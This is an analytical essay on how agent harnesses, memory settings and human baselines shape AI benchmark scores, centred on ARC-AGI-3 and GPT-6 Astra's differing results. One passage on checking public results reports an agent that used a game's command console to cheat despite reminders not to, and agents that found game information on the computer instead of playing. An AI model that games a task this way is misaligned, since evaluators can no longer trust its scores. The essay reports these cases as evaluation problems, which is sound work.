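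Every model's average score fell by 7% to 31% of its original value. GPT-5 dropped from 60.9 to 47.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48.4 to 45.0. Some individual scores rose because the larger collection happened to contain something useful. In one search task, an agent found details of an AI model by querying a catalog of models directly, whereas ordinary web searches had found only a brief description.

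Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same on both coding benchmarks with the larger collection of tools as with the smaller one, 26.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 27.5% on Terminal-Bench. On the reasoning benchmark, its score fell from 61.3% to 24.0%. Anyone looking only at the coding results would have concluded that the extra tools made no difference.

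## Deciding whether to test the model alone or the agent with its tools

GPT-5 did much worse when Li and colleagues gave it access to more tools. The model was the same in both runs, so any GPT-5 score depends partly on the tools and software the tester supplies. A tester can keep the surrounding software to a minimum and credit the score to the model, or test the complete agent that customers use. Both approaches are reasonable, but they support different claims, and people who announce AGI seldom say which claim they are making.

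### The case for the whole agent

In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They expect that isolating the model will become impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. ARC Prize already has this problem. It gives models no tools on ARC-AGI-3, but it can't see whether a model uses any behind its developer's API (the interface through which outside programs send it requests).

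The line between model and harness also changes over time, because something a tester would have called a harness can become part of the model a few years later. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers outside OpenAI first used it with GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and eventually sold the result as a model, o1.

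Burnell and colleagues add that a result for the model alone doesn't show how the system will perform once it has its tools. They also point out that the human brain has modules of its own, and nobody tests people with some of them removed. That comparison supports testing a system with the parts it always has. It is weaker support for including a harness, because a person brings the same brain to every test while a developer can write new software for each one.

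OpenAI made a more specific argument in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, since someone has always chosen the settings, the prompts and the harness. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each action and to keep that reasoning available afterward, but ARC Prize's harness discarded it after every move. A test that removes something a model has learned to rely on partly measures how well the model works without it. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. It benefits from that recommendation, but its objection to the harness is still a good one.

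The description of agents in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the problem is hard to avoid. A model by itself remembers nothing between steps. It sees only what the harness puts into the next prompt, so the harness determines which earlier moves, error messages and plans the model can take into account. On a task with many steps, then, testing "the model alone" means testing it in a very simple harness.

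### Whose intelligence is in the harness

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their recommendation. If the score describes the whole system, a better harness counts as making the system more intelligent, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a question about a historical event tests search rather than memory if the system can look the event up.

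An agent's score may also partly reflect the intelligence of the person who wrote its harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this by publishing a harness that replays moves recorded from human players and scores 100% on its public games. A less extreme harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness's strategy evidently suited only some of the games.

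Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found a harness that contained part of the test. The benchmark, TAU-bench Airline, has agents handle requests from airline customers. One of the agents supplied with it included worked examples to imitate, some of which were actual test tasks. The researchers noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results.

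It therefore matters who wrote the harness, and sometimes the model can write it. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, try them on five practice games and revise the code twice. Results across 27 attempts ranged from zero to nearly perfect. A good score didn't ensure that the next revision would work on other games, or even keep what already worked. When a model succeeds this way, it is much harder to credit the result to a human builder, although people still wrote the starting program and chose the practice games. But the model has also had practice, so the result no longer shows what it can do without it.

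The remaining objection is that letting each company bring its own harness is unfair, because readers can't tell whether a company has the better model or the better engineers. Readers may not know that the harnesses differ. News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that its own launch story had made the same comparison.

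A shared harness can be unfair too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. A shared harness can also favor a model that was trained to work with it over one that wasn't.

### ARC Prize's default and Chollet's rule

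When ARC Prize launched its benchmark, it gave every model on the official leaderboard the same short prompt and no tools. Results obtained with a harness went on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation doesn't normally verify. It reasoned that a future AGI wouldn't need help designed for a particular task, since ordinary people can play the games without any help or preparation.

ARC Prize still tests models without added tools by default. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, models can't run code unless the foundation enables this for a particular test and says so in the published settings. The foundation also keeps web search off because a search could leak the private games onto the web. But it now reports ARC-AGI-3 results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses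 the company's own methods for preserving reasoning and condensing long histories.

Chollet explained the distinction behind this change when he replied to OpenAI in the summer. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He accepted general-purpose API settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every API user could turn on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons unequal, but he thought this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

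Chollet's rule works well for keeping the builder's intelligence out of the results. A setting that OpenAI made for long ChatGPT conversations can't contain a strategy for an unpublished puzzle game. The rule also requires that everyone can use the setting, which stops a company from preparing something special for the test. The rule is less helpful for comparing companies' models, because someone testing a Claude model can't use an OpenAI setting.

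Chollet's wording is also looser than ARC Prize's original policy. *ARC-AGI-3* counted even choosing which tools to include as human help. Under Chollet's wording, a person could try dozens of general-purpose tools, keep the three that raise the score most, and argue that none was made for the benchmark.

### A notes file, a code interpreter and a ready-made kit

Suppose a tester gives an agent an empty file in which it can write anything. The file passes because nobody designed it for the benchmark, any developer can provide one, and the Standard harness already allows something similar. The file would fail if the tester added headings such as "objects that move", "what each button does" and "likely goal", because the agent could learn from them what kind of test it is taking.

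A file that the agent keeps from one game to the next is harder to classify. It contains no human advice, but by the tenth game the agent is no longer a newcomer. *Continual-ARC* (2026) suggests that such notes may help less than expected. It gave agents a series of puzzles like those in the first ARC test, then held-out puzzles built from the same 160 basic operations. Several harnesses could store what the agent learned, but none measurably improved results on the held-out puzzles. One Qwen model solved 18 of 100 in a harness of this kind and 31 in a simple loop with no memory. After the researchers trained the network itself, it solved 47 to 52, though some of that gain came from learning to operate the harness. So a notes file can lower a score, at least for a model that hasn't learned to use one.

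A code interpreter also passes Chollet's rule as he worded it, because it is general-purpose and developers can easily add one. ARC Prize nevertheless leaves it out by default, with good reason. The rule is about where the help came from, but for a code interpreter it matters more what the help replaces. ARC-AGI-3 tests planning, among other abilities, and a short program can search thousands of routes through a maze and return the best one. The model still has to work out the rules of the game and write them down correctly, which is impressive in its own way, but the search program has then done some of the planning that human players did in their heads.

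The hardest case is a complete kit. Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 99.95%. Its makers describe it as a product for general use, and anyone can download it. Whether it passes depends on what the team wrote in the prompts, which options they turned on, and whether they had studied the public games first. An outsider would have trouble judging these things from the product's description.

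A practical check is to freeze the harness, including its prompts and settings, and run it on unfamiliar tasks of another kind. If it improves those results too, it is a general improvement. If the benefit disappears, the harness probably contained something specific to the games. This check takes more work than applying Chollet's rule, but it doesn't require guessing what the builders intended.

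### Giving people the same tools

When people take the same test as the AI, the calculator problem is easily solved by giving a calculator to everyone or to no one. Burnell and colleagues want human participants to have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. People in ARC Prize's study had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the fair comparison seems to be with a model that had neither.

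But people also have a working memory. A player remembers why they pressed the last button, while the harness that OpenAI criticized erased the model's record of its reasons. Letting a model keep its reasoning gives it an ability that every human player had, unlike giving it a code interpreter, which no player had. On this view, the Provider Adapter's memory is closer to the human conditions than that of a harness that discards reasoning, although a model can keep a far more exact record of a long game than a person can.

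For most paid work, comparing an agent with people is pointless if the people can't use tools. An accountant without a spreadsheet is not a useful baseline for an agent that has one. People should therefore have a computer, web search if the agent has it, and a realistic amount of time. They also need to know how to use the tools, since a code interpreter is little help to someone who has never programmed.

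The time allowed can change whether the AI or people do better. *PaperBench* (2025) asked people with doctoral training in machine learning to reproduce the findings of research papers, with help from ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot if they wanted it. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, was ahead in the early hours, when the people were perhaps still reading, and would have won a test that stopped at 12 hours. The people were ahead after 24 hours and were still ahead at 36.

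Giving people AI tools changes the comparison again. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build other AI agents, let its human participants use Claude Code for about four hours per task. The AI agent scored lower than the better of two people on most tasks. With only two people per task, this is weak evidence that a skilled person still adds something to the AI. It can't show how the agent compares with a person working without AI. Kwa and colleagues warned that access to AI tools may have inflated the human scores on some of METR's research tasks. Those scores set the pass mark, so the tools may have made it harder for agents to pass.

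Comparing people and AI without tools measures what each can do unaided. Giving both the usual tools of a job measures which does the job better. Giving only the people an AI assistant, one about as good as the AI being tested, shows whether employing them is still worthwhile. Testing a claim that AI can replace workers requires this last comparison, because workers who could use AI probably will.

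Testers have to describe whichever comparison they choose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires developers to report, at a minimum, how much time people had and which resources they could use. It also points out that people, like models, can score below their real ability if they lack time, suitable tools or motivation.

### How much agent design changes the ranking

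If a harness added ten points to every model's score, testers could pick any harness and still rank the models correctly. Kapoor and colleagues checked whether harnesses affect all models equally. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. Researchers had previously tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

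On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on real websites, the ranking of models depended on the harness. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, which automates a browser, and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Testing every model in the same harness would therefore have favored one company. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracy scores were within two percentage points of each other.

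Kapoor and colleagues also built a generalist harness and compared it with specialized ones. The specialized harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. If a company reports its best score in each domain, each from a different harness, people have done some of the adapting that a general system should do for itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

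Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed old context and retried failed commands, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs, in percent:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
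| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model ranks first with each harness. The leads are small enough to be due to chance, and Kimi's lead in the middle column is one success in 200 attempts. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from a better harness are more convincing.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, uses a standard way to separate these effects:

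score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between runs

The interaction is what a pairing gains or loses beyond the separate effects of its model and harness. In the table, the overall average is 58.1. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 above that, and the full harness averages 5.1 above it. Adding these gives a predicted score of about 63.2 for the pair. The actual score was 65.5, so the interaction added about 2.3 points. If interactions are large compared with the differences between models, a ranking from any single harness is not trustworthy.

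Zhang and colleagues calculated that the variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, seem to have found the opposite. Across 54 benchmarks, the range of effects between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues picked three that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, while Shi and colleagues tested eight that ranged from the tiny GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. A different harness can easily change the ranking of similar models, but it is much less likely to lift a weak model above a strong one.

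Results from ordinary work tasks fit this explanation. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that no harness was best for every model. For nine of the ten models, the average score varied by 5 to 9.5 points between harnesses, and stronger models tended to vary less. Choosing the harness separately for each model, rather than using one for all, raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and hardly changed average scores. A shared harness was therefore fair enough on average, but it could still give a very misleading score for an individual model. On 26 tasks with images or other media, for example, Kimi-K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw.

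### Matching the test to the claim

In reply to the view that models and harnesses can't be separated, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two purposes. A company deploying an agent rightly cares only about the combination, but someone who ranks models is making a claim about the models alone. For rankings, they accept either testing all the models with the same harness or testing every combination of at least two models and two harnesses. They also propose a "harness card" that lists the tools, memory, retry rules, checks, limits and points where a person must give approval.

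A third kind of claim is about what AI can do if someone makes a serious effort. A government worried about misuse needs to know this, because an attacker won't limit themselves to the standard harness. A custom harness is legitimate for testing these claims, provided that the score comes from held-out tasks and testers don't present it as the model's unaided ability.

A claim of general capability can take any of these forms. In each case the harness should stay the same across every domain the claim covers, or the developer should disclose who changed it and how.

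| Claim | What to test | Tools for the people compared | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is capable, or better than another model | The model in a minimal shared harness, then in a second harness to see whether the result holds | None that the model lacks | Prompt, memory between steps, reasoning setting, limits on steps and time, any known tools behind the API |
| The product can do the work | The agent as customers receive it, on the work they would give it | The usual tools of the job, including AI if workers use it | Versions of the model and harness, tools, permissions, human help, cost per task |
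| AI can achieve this with enough effort | The best agent anyone can build, on held-out tasks | The best available, with ample time | Who built the harness, what they knew about the test, time and money spent, number of attempts |

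## How the surrounding software changed scores on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best-known case of a harness, the software surrounding a model, changing an AI's result. Earlier models had even larger gaps between their scores on the same test. Interpreting these gaps requires knowing how the games work, how ARC Prize scores them and how well people do.

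The benchmark consists of 135 puzzle games from ARC Prize's own studio. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and can use up to five keys, an undo key and, in some games, clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, and tried to make the games unlike existing ones.

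In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the goal is to recreate a pattern in the top-left corner, and that this requires turning the bucket the right way before dipping it. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished it.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, for its official tests of companies' models, and it reserves the last 55 for its competition. Public and semi-private scores come from different tests, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, which fits the paper's account.

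### Counting actions

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions the AI needs to complete each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level the AI doesn't complete counts as zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason, take notes or run code for any length of time without losing points. To save money, ARC Prize stops its official runs at five times the human count, or 50 actions in this example.

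Later levels count more toward a game's score. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An AI takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, and fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 32%. The total score is the average of the scores for all games.

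The baseline was originally the second-best result among about ten people playing the game for the first time, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules on April 14, 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline is now the median result among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if an even number completed it. A level can now score up to 115%, so a very fast level can make up for a slow one in the same game, but the total still can't exceed 100%.

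ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had distorted the old baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing that it could rule out the shortest route. A player who guessed right could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually from a panel of about ten. This doesn't mean that a typical person would get an RHAE of 100%. In the foundation's records of the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

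OpenAI estimated from the same kind of records that the average tester would score 48%, so a model that scores 48% on the public set does about as well as an average member of the public. Scoring 100% is a much higher standard, because it requires completing every level about as efficiently as the median person who succeeded.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get a striking result. The contrast is misleading, since the human figure counts games that anyone finished and the AI figure measures one system's efficiency. But harsh scoring can't explain why AI scores were so low. A model that completed every level with five times the baseline number of actions would still get 4%. A score of 0.5% therefore means that the model completed at most about an eighth of the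 levels, counted by weight.

### Near zero in the spring

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score of any major model at the launch in March 2026, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the April rules, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. These differences are too small to show which company had the better model.

One sentence in the prompt may have contributed to some models' low scores. The harness carried each model's reply over to its next turn, so a model could leave itself notes. The prompt mentioned this, but models from OpenAI and Google tended to reply with only a move. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation then rewrote the prompt to say explicitly that replies carried over. The foundation did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would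 have cost about $40,000. Opus 4.8 set the record with 1.5%, but the six models' scores may understate what they could have done with the new prompt.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth move that it could rotate the bucket and dip it, but it never combined the two. Both models mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level despite misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the same mistake into the second level and never recovered.

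GPT-5.5 sometimes described the right rule and then went back to guessing which game it was playing. This is likely when a model loses its reasoning after each move, which OpenAI later found its models did in this harness. Opus 4.7's mistakes look different because it stuck to a wrong theory, which a better memory could have reinforced.

The harness built at Duke University could help a model do much better by letting it write Python code to search the record of past moves, instead of rereading the whole record or losing the older parts. The Duke researchers developed the harness on three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the others. With the harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 and 0% on bp35.

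ARC Prize concluded that results from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. That conclusion is too strong, because tr87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked on. The Duke team's entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 50.2% on the public set. If that entry used the same harness, then even with full marks on the three practice games, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. The harness failed on bp35, but that is one of the two public games that the fewest people finished.

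### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI's experiment in July changed only how GPT-5.6 Sol's memory worked. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind those moves, and had to interpret the game again each turn. OpenAI's version kept the earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model could continue from it.

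The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, this limit fits about 42 screens, but a single level can take a person 50 moves. Sol could therefore lose the record of how a level began before finishing it. Compaction replaces this deletion with a summary of what the model has learned.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI says Sol produced less because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch before each move. The experiment gave Sol no new tools and no advice about the games, so it is good evidence that the official harness had been lowering the model's score. Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

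The Decoder reported that Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. The two scores don't show which model was better, because Opus 5's came from the semi-private games and the official harness. Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at High (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other developers changed much more than the memory settings. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent writes a Python program that imitates the game. The agent checks whether the program reproduces everything seen so far, corrects it, and then uses it to plan. Since RHAE counts only moves in the real game, the agent can try any number of moves in its own copy without lowering its score. This agent scored 58.1% on the public set with GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on the semi-private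 set in the official harness.

Nvidia's researchers used a similar approach in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). Their harness, NOOA, instructs the model to reduce each screen to the few facts that matter, write code that predicts the effect of a move, and revise the code whenever a prediction fails. The agent left working code of this kind in 22 of the 25 games. Sol's results make it possible to compare three harnesses with the same model and the same public games:

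| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| NOOA | 85.1% |

Better memory raised the score by 25 points, and NOOA scored another 47 points above that. The 47-point difference is harder to interpret because NOOA has its own form of memory, as well as code and a recommended method of solving the games. NOOA's human builders supplied the method, and the people in ARC Prize's study had no such advice.

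After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, three teams reported scores of 95% or higher with it. Nvidia scored 100% with AVO, a coding agent it had previously used to speed up programs for its chips. AVO keeps a lasting record of what it has tried, and a separate supervisor can redirect it when it gets stuck. It completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent* reports scores of 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5% in three runs with a harness whose only tool is a Python session. Pooling the best results from all three runs gives 99.97%. Strands Agents reported 99.95% with an agent that wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games.

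Nvidia's announcement opens with a rise from 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents makes almost the same comparison. Both compare a score on the public games with Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. Nvidia later acknowledges that the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed, and that the difference between the two scores doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The improvement is probably still large, but neither team has measured its size.

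The harnesses were also less independent of the benchmark than their makers' descriptions suggest. Nvidia took parts of AVO's game interface from VISTA, another team's system for playing ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents advertises its harness as the same one its customers use, but its published code relies on tools and a routine adapted from PRO-LONG, a harness that ARC Prize had already tested on these games. Prime Intellect changed only the prompt, but modeled the new one on PRO-LONG's. The agents therefore benefited from what other people had learned about playing ARC-AGI-3, although the answers were not built in.

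A general coding harness was not enough by itself to ensure high scores. In May, ARC Prize's adapted version of OpenClaw, which had memory and could run code, scored 5.2% on the public set. Prime Intellect ran Opus 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, and both models scored lower than in the official tests. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, The Decoder had expected Claude Code to help.

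The public results also need more checking than the official ones. An agent that can run commands may find information about a game somewhere on the computer instead of learning it by playing. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* reports leaks of this kind in its earlier harnesses and describes how the final version closed the ones found in an audit. Prime Intellect saw Prime Agent take a more deliberate shortcut in a different game, Factorio. Despite reminders not to cheat, the agent used the game's command console to put materials directly into its machines. The community scores are unverified, so readers depend on developers to check their own logs for such problems.

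### GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with both of its official harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model relies on its own notes, while the Provider Adapter uses the two kinds of memory that had helped Sol. ARC Prize repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
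|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two widely quoted scores come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

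Reasoning effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but hardly affected them in the Provider Adapter. With effort set to none, the model scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. At that setting the model should have little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the fuller game history that compaction allows.

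Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps with no private reasoning it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which it could keep, while at low effort it lost the thinking it did in private. This is only a guess, but it would fit the view that memory was the main obstacle.

Better memory also made the tests cheaper and faster. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time. Even so, Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize had paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they finished.

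All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, and some cost almost five times that limit. If the limit cut short any earlier model's games, part of Astra's lead over that model may come from a larger budget.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The percentage score doesn't show this because it is capped at 100% for any system that completes everything at roughly the human rate. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even when it could solve the games.

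Scores still differed between harnesses in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness and 100% in the one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That was the first perfect score, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was about nine points ahead in the standard harness, with 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

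### A handicap removed or help added

The Provider Adapter's memory meets Chollet's rule for acceptable settings, and it brings the model's conditions closer to those of the human players. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would probably play badly too, and their score would not be a fair measure of how well they could solve puzzles. Most of the difference between Astra's two scores therefore seems to come from removing a handicap.

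The Standard harness still has some merit, because it gives every model the information it needs and the chance to write notes, and deciding what to write down is a useful skill. Fable 5.2 scored 79% under these conditions, so a model can do fairly well. But the lower score measures puzzle solving and note taking together, so treating it as the model's true intelligence gives note taking a lot of weight. That might be appropriate for an assistant that has to hand over unfinished work. A claim about learning new skills is better tested with the model's normal memory, as long as the result names the harness.

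Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. That is a fair measure of how much the harness mattered, but the title goes too far. Sol had the same two kinds of memory in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%. The games were different, but that is unlikely to explain the gap of about 60 points between Sol and Astra. Most of the gap must come from Astra being a better model for these games.

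The harnesses from outside developers, NOOA and AVO, gave their models help that the human players didn't have. NOOA included instructions on how to approach the games, and AVO included a supervisor to help when it got stuck. Their scores are good evidence that today's models can solve unfamiliar games as part of a well-designed system, but much weaker evidence of what the models can do by themselves.

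### Practice at similar games

Models also improved within the official harness, and a better harness can't explain that progress. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% there, and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize credited better logical reasoning. Opus 5 turned some of the puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before.

But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder suggested that the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring and for correcting its mistakes. Such training wouldn't require access to the secret games, and there is no direct evidence that Anthropic did it.

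Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, offers a partial check on the ARC-AGI-3 results. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. This was an improvement over Opus 4.8, but a much smaller one than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

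Ning thinks this pattern fits a model that has practiced on puzzles of the same type, though he accepts that Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though by a smaller amount.

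The smaller gain on Witness is a reason to discount the jump on ARC-AGI-3 somewhat, but it's unclear by how much because the tests have different scales. A 10-point gain on one may be as hard to achieve as a 30-point gain on the other. A better check would be to give several models many new games of varying familiarity and see whether their scores fall faster than people's as the games become less familiar. The same doubt applies to Astra, which OpenAI released more than five months after the format became public.

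### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still held that position in September. It considers Astra a major advance that meets the benchmark's challenge. But the games are small and predictable. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal that the player can reach. Much work outside games has no such goal, so the person doing it has to decide what a good result would be.

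This is a sound reason, given ARC Prize's definition of AGI. Failing these games would have been evidence that Astra is not an AGI, but solving them only removes one possible counterexample. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where GPT-6.2 Astra was about 30 points short of a perfect score in November.

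## Choosing tasks that cover more than software

ARC-AGI-3 consists of one kind of task, and so do most coding benchmarks. Testing a claim of general capability requires a wider range of tasks. A tester can list mental abilities and find tasks for each one, draw tasks from many occupations, or invent tasks that are new to every system. With any of these methods, an agent may be able to turn some of the tasks into programming problems.

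### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, lists eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, that draw on the others. It describes abilities rather than finished tests, so the tasks in this table are only illustrations.

| Faculty | What it covers | A possible task |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting images, sound and text | Count the people in a crowded photograph |
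| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, including movement and computer control | Read a story aloud with suitable emotion |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters while still noticing unexpected changes | Check a long contract for wrong dates, but stop if an urgent message arrives |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction | Watch someone operate an unfamiliar machine three times, then operate it |
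| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it over time | Remember to mention an unpaid bill when a certain customer next writes |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from premises or evidence | Find the likeliest cause of a power cut from five witness reports |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own abilities and monitoring one's own thinking | Estimate the chance that each of 100 answers is right, and choose ten to recheck |
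| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks | Sort cards by color, then work out from feedback that the rule has changed to shape |
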